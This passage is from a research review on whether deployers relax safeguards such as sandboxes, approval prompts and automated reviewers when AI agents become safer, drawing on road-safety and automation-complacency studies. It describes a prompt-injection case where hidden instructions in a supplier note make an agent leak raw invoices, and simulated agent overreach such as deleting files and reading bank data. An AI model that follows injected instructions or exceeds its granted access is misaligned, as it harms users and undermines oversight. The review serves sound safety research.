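NASCAR, the main US stock-car racing series, removes many of the differences that complicate road data. Sobel told a reporter for Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that it let him compare the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, as their cars became safer. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence of an offset, with drivers becoming more reckless as cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that reckless driving rose by about 2% when cars became 10% safer. To check that the result didn't come from newcomers, Sobel and Nesbit also followed five drivers with long careers, who had more accidents as well.

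Injuries still fell. If 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, and each accident is 10% less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra accidents offset about 18% of the reduction.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single rule that required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. They report, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, that the rule "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" but increased the number of accidents per race. The additional accidents offset little of the drivers' gain in safety, but they put spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint did not protect, in more danger.

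The result for Formula One is less comforting. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes had no effect on the number of driver casualties on average, meaning that changes in driver behavior fully offset them. The estimate is probably imprecise because the period is short and the sport is small. Still, it suggests that the NASCAR figure doesn't apply to all racing drivers.

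Racing drivers may have little room to compensate for safer cars, because they may already be driving close to the limit of what the car can do. Racing may therefore not produce the largest offsets, even though drivers win by turning safety into speed. Trammell's model has the same ceiling on compensation, which makes the offset partial.

### Masks and HIV drugs

In medicine, one person's protection sometimes changes another person's behavior. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but the added risk offset no more than part of the mask's benefit. Deployers are in a similar position when they decide whether to relax their own safeguards in response to protection the provider has built into the model.

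Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people take to avoid catching HIV. Some doctors and officials have worried that patients who take it will have riskier sex. *Give PrEP a chance* questions whether risk compensation is a valid way to think about this, partly because later work discredited Peltzman's results. That argument is weak on its own, because the Munich taxi drivers could still have driven faster even if Peltzman's estimate was wrong. The paper's distinction between compensation and disinhibition is more useful. Someone who compensates accepts a certain risk in exchange for a benefit, while someone who is disinhibited, by alcohol for example, has stopped caring about the risk. Only someone who compensates should respond to how safe the protection is.

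PrEP also shows how compensation can cause harm that the original safety metric doesn't capture. PrEP protects against HIV but not other sexually transmitted infections, so a patient who stops using condoms because of it may remain very unlikely to catch HIV but become much more likely to catch another infection. Likewise, a deployer might remove a sandbox because a new model resists prompt injection, even though the sandbox also contained ordinary mistakes. Prompt injection tests would not show the added risk from those mistakes.

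### The case against a fixed level of risk

Wilde's theory requires a full offset in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with the seat-belt evidence. Evans and Graham, who studied all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987, rejected risk homeostasis because occupant deaths fell by about as much as engineers had predicted. The timing is even harder to reconcile with the theory. If drivers gradually return to an accepted level of risk, the benefit of a belt law should fade, but Anderson and colleagues found that occupant deaths fell by about 5% in the year a strict law took effect and were more than 8% lower four or more years later.

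Critics also point to the long decline in road deaths. LibreTexts gives a US rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.17 in 2017. Wilde's defenders reply that the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road, and the ILO Encyclopaedia accepts that safety measures can reduce accidents per mile. If safer cars let people travel faster, they could cover more miles in each hour at the same hourly risk. But this doesn't explain the decline, because average speeds would have had to rise by 48% to keep deaths per hour constant. A defender can still say that Americans came to accept less risk over those years, but that is open to Adams's objection that the theory is untestable.

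Risk homeostasis also doesn't easily explain safety measures that do harm. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. Painted crossings attracted more pedestrians, but even after allowing for this, the risk per person was about twice as high. The paint probably made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. Towns may also have painted the more dangerous crossings first, which could explain some of the difference. In any case, changes in behavior offset anywhere from none to more than all of the safety benefit, depending on the measure, so people don't seem to be holding their risk at a constant level.

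### When people compensate

James Hedlund surveyed the evidence in a 2000 lecture and proposed that the size of the offset depends on four conditions. As Vrolix summarises them, people are more likely to compensate if they notice the safety measure, if it affects them, if they have a motive to change their behaviour, and if they are free to change it.

Most drivers don't know about the steel beams inside their car doors, so hardly anyone drives faster because of them. Without release notes and published test results, deployers would know about as little about much of a model's safety training. Publishing less might well make them less likely to relax their own safeguards, but it would also deprive careful deployers of the measurements they need to decide which controls are still worth having.

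A measure affects people, in Hedlund's sense, if it changes how the task feels or how dangerous it seems. A model that makes fewer visible mistakes clearly does this. A model that stops more often for confirmation also does, because the interruptions are unpleasant, like the uncomfortable motorcycle helmet in Hedlund's example. Its user may switch to auto-approve out of irritation without feeling any safer, which would be convenience rather than compensation. The sense of danger can also fade when the equipment hasn't changed. Building Speed counted only eight full-time NASCAR drivers in 2015 who had raced in the years when drivers were still dying on the track. Many developers who use agents have likewise never seen one destroy anything.

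The main motive for most deployers to relax safeguards is speed, as it was for the developer who skipped permissions. An agent that works for six hours without a question is worth much more than one that stops every ten minutes. Deployers are therefore more like taxi drivers, who can fit in more fares if they drive faster, than like commuters with seat belts. The motive is weaker for a company whose agent writes one report overnight, because the company gains nothing from having it at 2 a.m. instead of 5 a.m.

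Deployers are also unusually free to change their behaviour. Hedlund observed that traffic laws control drivers only nominally, because police enforce most of them loosely. A company's written policy on agents can be just as nominal if employees choose their own settings, as could the OpenAI staff who exempted every command beginning with "python". If an administrator locks the settings, employees can compensate only by giving the agent more important work. The offset should therefore be smaller in companies that do this than among developers who use their own machines.

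Vrolix also reports Elvik's list of conditions, which overlaps with Hedlund's but adds that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Drivers notice improved brakes every time they stop, but they learn what an airbag does only in a crash. The contrast between the Munich taxis and the seat-belt laws fits this pattern well. The neck restraint in NASCAR is one exception. Some US insurance studies also found that injury claims rose when car models gained airbags, although in a comparison of four pairs of years, claims rose in only two.

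Safety training makes an AI agent's failures rarer, as brakes do for crashes, while backups and restricted credentials limit the damage, as seat belts do. If Elvik is right, deployers will compensate more for a better-behaved model than for a better backup system, so the low offsets in the seat-belt studies will understate their response to safer models.

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes an experiment that suggests how large an offset can be when all of these conditions hold. Drivers waited at a junction and judged the last moment at which they could safely cross in front of an approaching car. The experimenters set the waiting car to accelerate strongly or weakly, and let the drivers try it out first. Strong acceleration gave the drivers an extra half-second of margin. They used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, an offset of 74%, but were still a little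 safer than with weak acceleration.

### How a deployer differs from a driver

These drivers all chose their own speed and would have been in the car if it crashed. A deployer is often an organisation, where one person reads the provider's test results, another sets the permissions and a third deals with the damage. This could make compensation weaker, since the person who knows that the model is safer may not be able to change the permissions. An organisation can also count failures over thousands of tasks before it decides whether to relax its safeguards, which no driver can do.

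Organisations don't reliably use that advantage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of industrial disasters to argue that organisations systematically underestimate risk. A common mistake is to accept a manufacturer's word that a component rarely fails, which gives "a false sense of control" over the whole system. In the paper's example, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. A deployer makes a similar mistake if it relies on a model's safety record from tests that gave the model far less access than the deployer plans to. These mistakes can happen without anyone wanting more risk, so an organisation can end up more exposed than a driver who compensates on purpose.

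The other big difference is that much of the harm from an agent can fall on the deployer's customers, just as NASCAR pit crews faced more accidents but got no restraint of their own. Drivers who speed because they have better brakes still have good reason not to crash, since they could be hurt themselves. Deployers can bear less of the harm they cause, so the offsets measured on roads may well be too low for them.

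## Laboratory studies of people who supervise reliable machines

Unlike a driver who speeds up because of better brakes, someone who supervises a machine can become less safe without choosing to, because it is hard to keep watching something that almost never goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can, which usually leaves the operators to watch the automatic controls and take over if they fail.

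Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both jobs. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Deployers have the same problem when they replace a person with an automated reviewer.

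Taking over is hard because skills fade without use and it takes time to work out what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly can't do that, and the automatic controls may have hidden a growing fault by correcting for it until it was too large to control. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most operator training. Someone who learns to program with agents may never get the years of practice that the developer who stopped writing code in 2025 can still draw on.

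The operator may also be unable to tell whether the machine is right. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Software is somewhat easier to check than a chemical reaction because a developer can stop the agent and run tests before releasing anything, though tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for.

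Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and AI models often don't. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave models written radiology cases that contained both a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. GPT-4o, an older model, mentioned the urgent problem in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but in nearly all cases when asked for all significant findings. A doctor who saw only a competent answer about the nodule would have no sign that anything was missing. Shin argues that such omissions compound with the doctor's own complacency, but the experiments included no doctors.

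### Steady and changing reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people catch a machine's failures. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. In some conditions, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. In others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

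After about 20 minutes, people who also had other work to do were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

The experiment mainly compared automated routines whose reliability stayed constant with routines whose reliability changed, and some of the constant ones performed poorly. It suggests that deployers will watch any model less closely once it has behaved the same way for a while. Frequent model releases could even keep users watching more closely, if users noticed that each new model made different mistakes. Although the experiment is often used as evidence that people stop watching good machines, it doesn't show that deployers will watch a safer model less closely than a worse one.

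The 20-minute delay is consistent with complacency developing with exposure. The results for monitoring alone suggest that someone who only watches a single agent should do better than the developer with six agent windows open, at least for a while. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could pay attention to an uneventful display.

Making a machine fail more often on purpose might keep its operators alert. Bainbridge advised against this because operators would stop trusting the machine. The simulator results suggest that it could still work, so a deployer would have to weigh better attention against lost trust. Planting a few harmless test errors and telling staff about them afterwards might be a reasonable compromise, but neither Bainbridge nor the simulator study tested this.

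### Experience, training and the degree of automation

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both beginners and experts become complacent, and that simple practice isn't enough to overcome complacency. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in which people rely on a decision aid instead of checking for themselves. They may miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. This bias affects teams as well as individuals.

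Telling staff to read more carefully after a bad incident therefore probably won't help much. Adding a second reviewer may not help much either, if both people start from the same recommendation. Training could still reduce these errors without eliminating them. Some of the bias may also have little to do with machines. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors reading chest X-rays performed about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

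A failure also tends to hurt performance more when the machine does more of the work. Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over by hand (−0.34). People also tended to know less about what was going on when more was automated (−0.29). No middle level of automation clearly gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

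The trade-off was steepest in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlations there were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. If an agent only explains why a database is slow, its user still has to find a fix. If the agent proposes a fix and asks for permission, the user doesn't have to think of one and will probably be less prepared if it goes wrong. Asking users to choose between several plans might keep them more involved than asking them to approve one.

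In the pooled experiments, it made no clear difference whether people had one task or several. This does not necessarily contradict the simulator result, because Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether people noticed a failure, while the pooled correlation of −0.34 describes how well they took over afterwards. Someone with nothing else to do could notice a failure immediately and still be out of practice at fixing it.

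The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They think complex technologies differ in kind from simple ones, so their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Their view seems too pessimistic about something as basic as attention, but it is a good reason not to apply the laboratory numbers to a software company. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not.

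### Risks that people choose

The people in these experiments didn't decide to take more risk, so none of this is risk compensation. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used a gambling task to study risks people choose to take. Participants inflate a balloon on a screen and earn 0.01 yuan for each pump. They can stop at any time and keep the money, but if the balloon bursts first, they earn nothing for it. They don't know when it will burst, so the number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst measures how much risk they accept.

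In the first experiment, 55 students inflated some balloons by hand, while a computer inflated others until the student told it to stop. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, so automation made them more cautious. Chen and Zhang attribute this to a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens. A simpler explanation may be that students stopped the computer early because the balloon could burst if they reacted too slowly.

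The second experiment avoided this problem by having the computer inflate every balloon. Only the way inflation started varied, from starting by itself to starting when the student pressed any key at any time. Students felt less in control when the computer played a larger part in starting it. They averaged 20.5 pumps when the balloon started by itself and 21.7 when they chose the moment but had to press a particular key. This difference is small, and the results for starting with any key did not differ significantly from those in the other conditions.

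The third experiment is closest to the question of safer models. The computer again inflated the balloons, but it sometimes flashed a warning when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. Before each balloon, the 51 students saw whether the chance of a warning was 20%, 50% or 80%. They averaged 32.5 pumps at 20%, 34.6 at 50% and 37.4 at 80%. Better protection led them to take more risk, as risk compensation predicts.

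They were probably right to do so. The warning came at 45% to 55% of a balloon's capacity, so a student who saw one at pump 25 could have worked out that the balloon would last until at least pump 45. Even without warnings, students would have earned the most on average by pumping about 40 times, because the balloons burst at random between the 20th and 80th pump. With the most reliable warnings, students came closest to that number and didn't burst significantly more balloons than with less reliable ones. The textbook driver whose car became twice as safe behaved similarly.

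Students felt a greater sense of agency, or control, when warnings were more reliable, but Chen and Zhang estimate that this accounted for only about a fifth of the increase in pumps. That estimate could be too high, because students rated their control after each balloon and the analysis used only balloons that had not burst. Someone who had just stopped in time after many pumps might well have felt in control because of that success.

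For a deployer, the unreliable warnings are more like a monitor that misses some dangerous actions than an agent that behaves badly. The experiment therefore suggests that people will accept more risk when they have a better external safeguard. It doesn't directly test whether they do the same when the agent itself becomes more cautious. A new agent that needs less input might also make its users feel less in control and so more careful, which could partly offset any increase in the risk they accept.

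### Writing secure code with an AI assistant

Experiments on security code are closer to the work that deployers do. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Everyone could search the internet.

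The people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When asked to add a name and an age to a database, 36% of them left it open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the people without the assistant. In this attack, someone types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. Another task called for a program that would open only files inside a certain folder. Of the people with the assistant, 12% solved this task securely, compared with 29% of the others. One participant accepted code that checked only whether the file's path began with the folder's name, which an attacker can get around.

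On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure than people without it. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than people who wrote secure ones. One participant, unsure about an encryption key, decided to test it later and said "I'll trust my AI for now". This looks like automation bias, but trust may not have caused the mistakes, since people who know more about security may both trust an assistant less and write better code. The sample was also small, and the difference in security across all five tasks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

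These results come from a model that developers no longer use, and more recent experiments have not found the same harm. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through a freelancing site and asked them to build part of a web application. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers gave each working program one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant, so the study found neither harm nor a reliable benefit. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

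The free and paid versions ran on different models, but developers with the paid version didn't trust it significantly more, and both groups reported adopting about 57% of its suggestions. This is some evidence that people don't automatically rely more on a better model. However, each developer used only one version, so nobody experienced a new model replacing an old one, as deployers do. Paying for a model also doesn't necessarily make people think it is safer.

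In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on GPT-4o, and a different task without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 91% of developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security, and no program was fully secure with or without it.

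The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two deliberately raised it in their instructions to Copilot. One of them asked for a security review, received sensible advice and finished the task without following it. Most developers, with or without Copilot, believed that their code was secure. On the Gmail task, five developers without Copilot recognised that their code was insecure, compared with two who had it. The difference was not significant, though it was in the same direction as the one Perry and colleagues found.

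Overconfidence about security therefore doesn't depend on having an AI assistant. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 connections that allowed outdated encryption but missed several of the problems in the Gmail programs. A review step like this could help even if the developer's attention doesn't improve, as long as someone makes sure it happens.

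The results of these three experiments may differ because the assistants improved, rather than because users became more careful. Perry and colleagues used a weaker assistant that often suggested insecure code, and people accepted it. With later assistants, people still accepted code without checking it thoroughly, but the code was no worse than what they would have written themselves, so their carelessness may have done less harm. The newer experiments still involved short tasks in which a person assembled the code, so they don't cover an agent that writes and runs code for hours with access to live systems.

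### Settings that the participants could not change

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the machine could do. Participants could watch less closely, pump a balloon for longer or accept more code, but they could not turn off an approval step or give the assistant the password to a customer database. The experiments can therefore show how quickly attention fades, and sometimes how much risk a person accepts, but not why an organisation changes its settings.

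Workers who can change the settings don't always choose more automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to how important skill is to the people who have it. In contrast, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a retrospective on her paper, describes how some developers removed safeguards by bypassing company procedures and built less dependable systems. They were tempted by the falling price of cloud computing, which had nothing to do with safety.

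The balloon task is the closest of these experiments to a deployer's choice, because students knew how reliable their protection was and decided how far to rely on it. But they played alone for small sums, and nobody else lost anything when a balloon burst.

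## Experiments on people approving what AI agents do

An approval prompt protects a deployer only if the person answering it refuses harmful or unwanted actions. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how often people refuse such actions when they are mixed with ordinary ones.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

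The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Having a person check every prompt as well as the reviewer would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got through. The benefit of adding a person might be even smaller in practice, since people who know that a reviewer has already allowed a command may check it less carefully.

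Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate didn't change. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from their own work, where developers accept nearly every prompt.

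*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a tired reviewer more actions can be less safe than sending fewer. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. If a filter showed a person only a third of the dangerous commands, but always early in a session, the person would block 17% of that third, or nearly 6% of all dangerous commands, compared with 5% if they saw every dangerous command after 50 other prompts. Both rates are low, so cutting the number of prompts wouldn't be enough on its own.

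People probably check commands on their own systems more carefully than the testers did. The testers had no stake in the code, and someone who approves a destructive command in a disposable test environment may be judging the risk correctly. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this experiment. That matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

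Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and the dangerous commands may have been the kind its reviewer catches best. Still, people would have to do six and a half times better than these testers to match the reviewer, and a stake in the code seems unlikely to make that much difference.

### An assistant that does more than its user asked

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach. In the overreaching actions, the assistant tried, for example, to read the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting, permanently delete an old work timesheet and buy a $25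 airport lounge pass.

The 113 participants, all US residents, used one of three kinds of control:

- Under per-action approval (34 people), they allowed or denied every action.
- Under automated review (44 people), a model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- Under standing rules (35 people), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five of the necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

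People blocked 60% of the overreach under per-action approval, 54% under automated review and 40% under their own standing rules. In the adjusted comparison, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review, but the second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

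Yan's automated reviewer did much worse than Anthropic's because it could only allow an action or ask the user. It flagged every case of overreach, but people approved 46% of them, even though they knew the assistant would ask when it was unsure. If the reviewer had blocked every action it flagged, it would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

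Yan found that standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. People using them took 129 seconds in total, including the time spent choosing their rules, compared with 142 seconds under per-action approval, but this saving was not reliable. People felt about equally in control in all three groups, so deployers probably can't judge a safeguard by how much in control they feel.

### Why people's own rules protected them less

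The rules usually left the decision to the user. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the user, who approved 133. So about nine tenths of the overreach that went ahead did so because the user had just approved it.

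These people were less safe because they approved 67% of the actions that came back to them, compared with a 40% approval rate among the people who judged every action. The rules themselves were not the cause, since people using them would have blocked about 61% of the overreach at the 40% rate, roughly the same as under per-action approval.

Part of that difference could come from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information were not asked about it later, so those who were asked were more permissive. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if people would have refused every action that their rules settled for them, they would still have approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%.

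Habituation doesn't explain it well either, because people with standing rules saw fewer prompts. Yan's explanation is that people could say what they preferred but wouldn't commit to it in advance. Choosing "Ask", which seems like a cautious compromise, only postpones the decision to a moment when the assistant has a plausible reason for the action it proposes. Before the day started, everyone had also answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. People with standing rules later approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

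It was also hard to write good rules with only four categories. A rule against all deletion would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate file that the user wanted gone, but not from reading someone's private data. In practice, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. The exception was private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category, perhaps because they couldn't know what the assistant would need.

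Another possibility is that people checked less carefully because they felt they had already dealt with safety when they wrote the rules. That would resemble crowding out, except that the earlier safety effort was their own. Yan's data can't be used to test this.

Yan registered the comparison of the three designs before collecting data, but the analyses of which rules people chose, what happened to each action and how often people approved it were exploratory. The 20-point gap is therefore better established than any explanation for it. One weakness is that Yan later recruited more people and put them all in the standing-rules group instead of assigning them randomly. Among the people recruited earlier, the gap was 25 points, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

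Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. When people had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many users would be happy with. As in Anthropic's experiment, no real money or data was at risk.

### What the prompt shows

People may approve a harmful action because the approval prompt doesn't show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the report contains the raw invoices.

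Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. People approved 55% of those actions when shown an ordinary approval prompt. When the prompt also gave the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log, they approved 32.5%. When the prompt arranged the same facts to show what the action would do, they approved 24.2%. The extra information accounted for most of the improvement, and the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. The analyses were exploratory.

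Better prompts also took longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best one, so 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Few developers would accept that delay for routine commands, but it could be worthwhile for the handful of actions that might do serious damage.

People blocked a much larger share of bad actions in these two smaller experiments than in Anthropic's, perhaps partly because bad actions were more common. They made up half of the decisions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and 7 of 18 actions in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. In experiments on labelling images, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed more targets when targets were rarer. Combining several people's judgments didn't solve this,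 and it made the results worse when most individuals missed the target. A safer agent takes fewer bad actions, so people might catch a smaller share of them.

### What a deployer loses by dropping the prompts

These results allow a rough estimate of how much of a safety gain deployers cancel if they respond to a safer model by turning off approval prompts and change nothing else. Suppose people had been blocking a share b of the old model's harmful actions, and the new model attempts 1/s as many (s is 2 if it attempts half as many, and 10 if it attempts a tenth). The offset, as a fraction of the safety gain, is then b / [(1 − b)(s − 1)].

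| What people had been blocking | Offset if the model attempts half as many | Offset if it attempts a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 16% | 2% |
| 60%, as under Yan's per-action approval | 148% | 16% |
| 76%, as with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt | 314% | 35% |

Turning off approval prompts reduces safety only slightly if a deployer's staff approve almost everything, but if they read the prompts carefully, it can leave the deployer less safe than before unless the new model is much safer than the old one.

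The estimate leaves out any wider access the deployer grants at the same time, which could matter more than the prompts. It also assumes the safer model's remaining mistakes are as easy to spot as the old model's. If they are harder to spot, the prompts would catch fewer of them, so dropping the prompts would offset less of the safer model's benefit.

### Evidence from people who think a system is safer

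Neither Anthropic nor Yan varied how safe the agent was or how safe people were told it was. They therefore measured how well people check an agent, but not whether people check a safer agent less or give it more access. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people give a safer agent more permissions, though several come close.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 205 people on what data an imagined assistant could share with other services. When the task needed all the data requested, 17.2% of people never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% when some of the data was unnecessary. Part of the increase could be because people had fewer chances to choose "always share", as only 5 questions involved unnecessary data and 15 didn't. But more people also chose "never share" at least once, which fewer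 questions can't explain. People seem to restrict an agent that asks for too much, so they might well give more access to one that doesn't.

Telling people that a system is safe has had less effect on what they entrust to it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to invest some of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance. They randomly assigned each person an automated adviser with no safety label, one with a certificate, one with mathematically proven behaviour, or a human adviser. People entrusted an average of €51,700 to the unlabelled system, €54,500 to the certified one and €56,000 to the proven one, but these differences were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of the proof between a €3,000 decrease and a €12,000 increase, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate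 effect.

Labels seem to change what people think of a system more than what they do with it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" made it seem more benevolent but didn't significantly change people's judgments about particular situations. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels that warned 2,610 people about an AI that tended to flatter its users. The more specific warnings slightly lowered trust in the AI but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

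Driving experiments suggest that descriptions can change how closely people supervise a machine. In one simulator study, 40 people used the same automated car after reading information that either raised or lowered their trust in it. The high-trust group watched the road less and took over more than a second later in an emergency. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with nobody in the other group. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system* (2020), 90 drivers received one of two descriptions of the same system. One called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do, and the other called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits. Many of the differences in confidence between the groups persisted after people had driven the car, and some grew.

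People also supervise more closely when the situation itself seems dangerous. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers in a simulator watched an automated car more and took over more often on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one. But the low-risk drive always came first, so the order could explain some of the difference.

Visible safeguards can reassure people too. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% of those who saw a single notice at the start detected anything wrong, compared with 25% of those interrupted by alerts. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact. Many people who missed the attack said afterwards that they trusted the agent more, particularly if they had seen repeated reminders or alerts. In *Safety Nudges*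 (2026), which tested warnings about individual chatbot answers, one user felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". On average, though, users became more sceptical of the chatbot's answers, so the warnings may reassure only some people.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would vary the agent's actual safety separately from what developers are told about it. Researchers could recruit developers who already use coding agents and have them work for two weeks on copies of their own projects. Everyone would start with a sandbox, approval prompts and no network access, and could loosen these settings at any time. Payment should depend on finished tasks, with deductions for damage, so that people have reasons both to relax their safeguards and to keep them.

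The researchers would randomly assign each developer to one of four groups:

| | Description emphasises the model's limits | Description calls the model "more cautious" |
|---|---|---|
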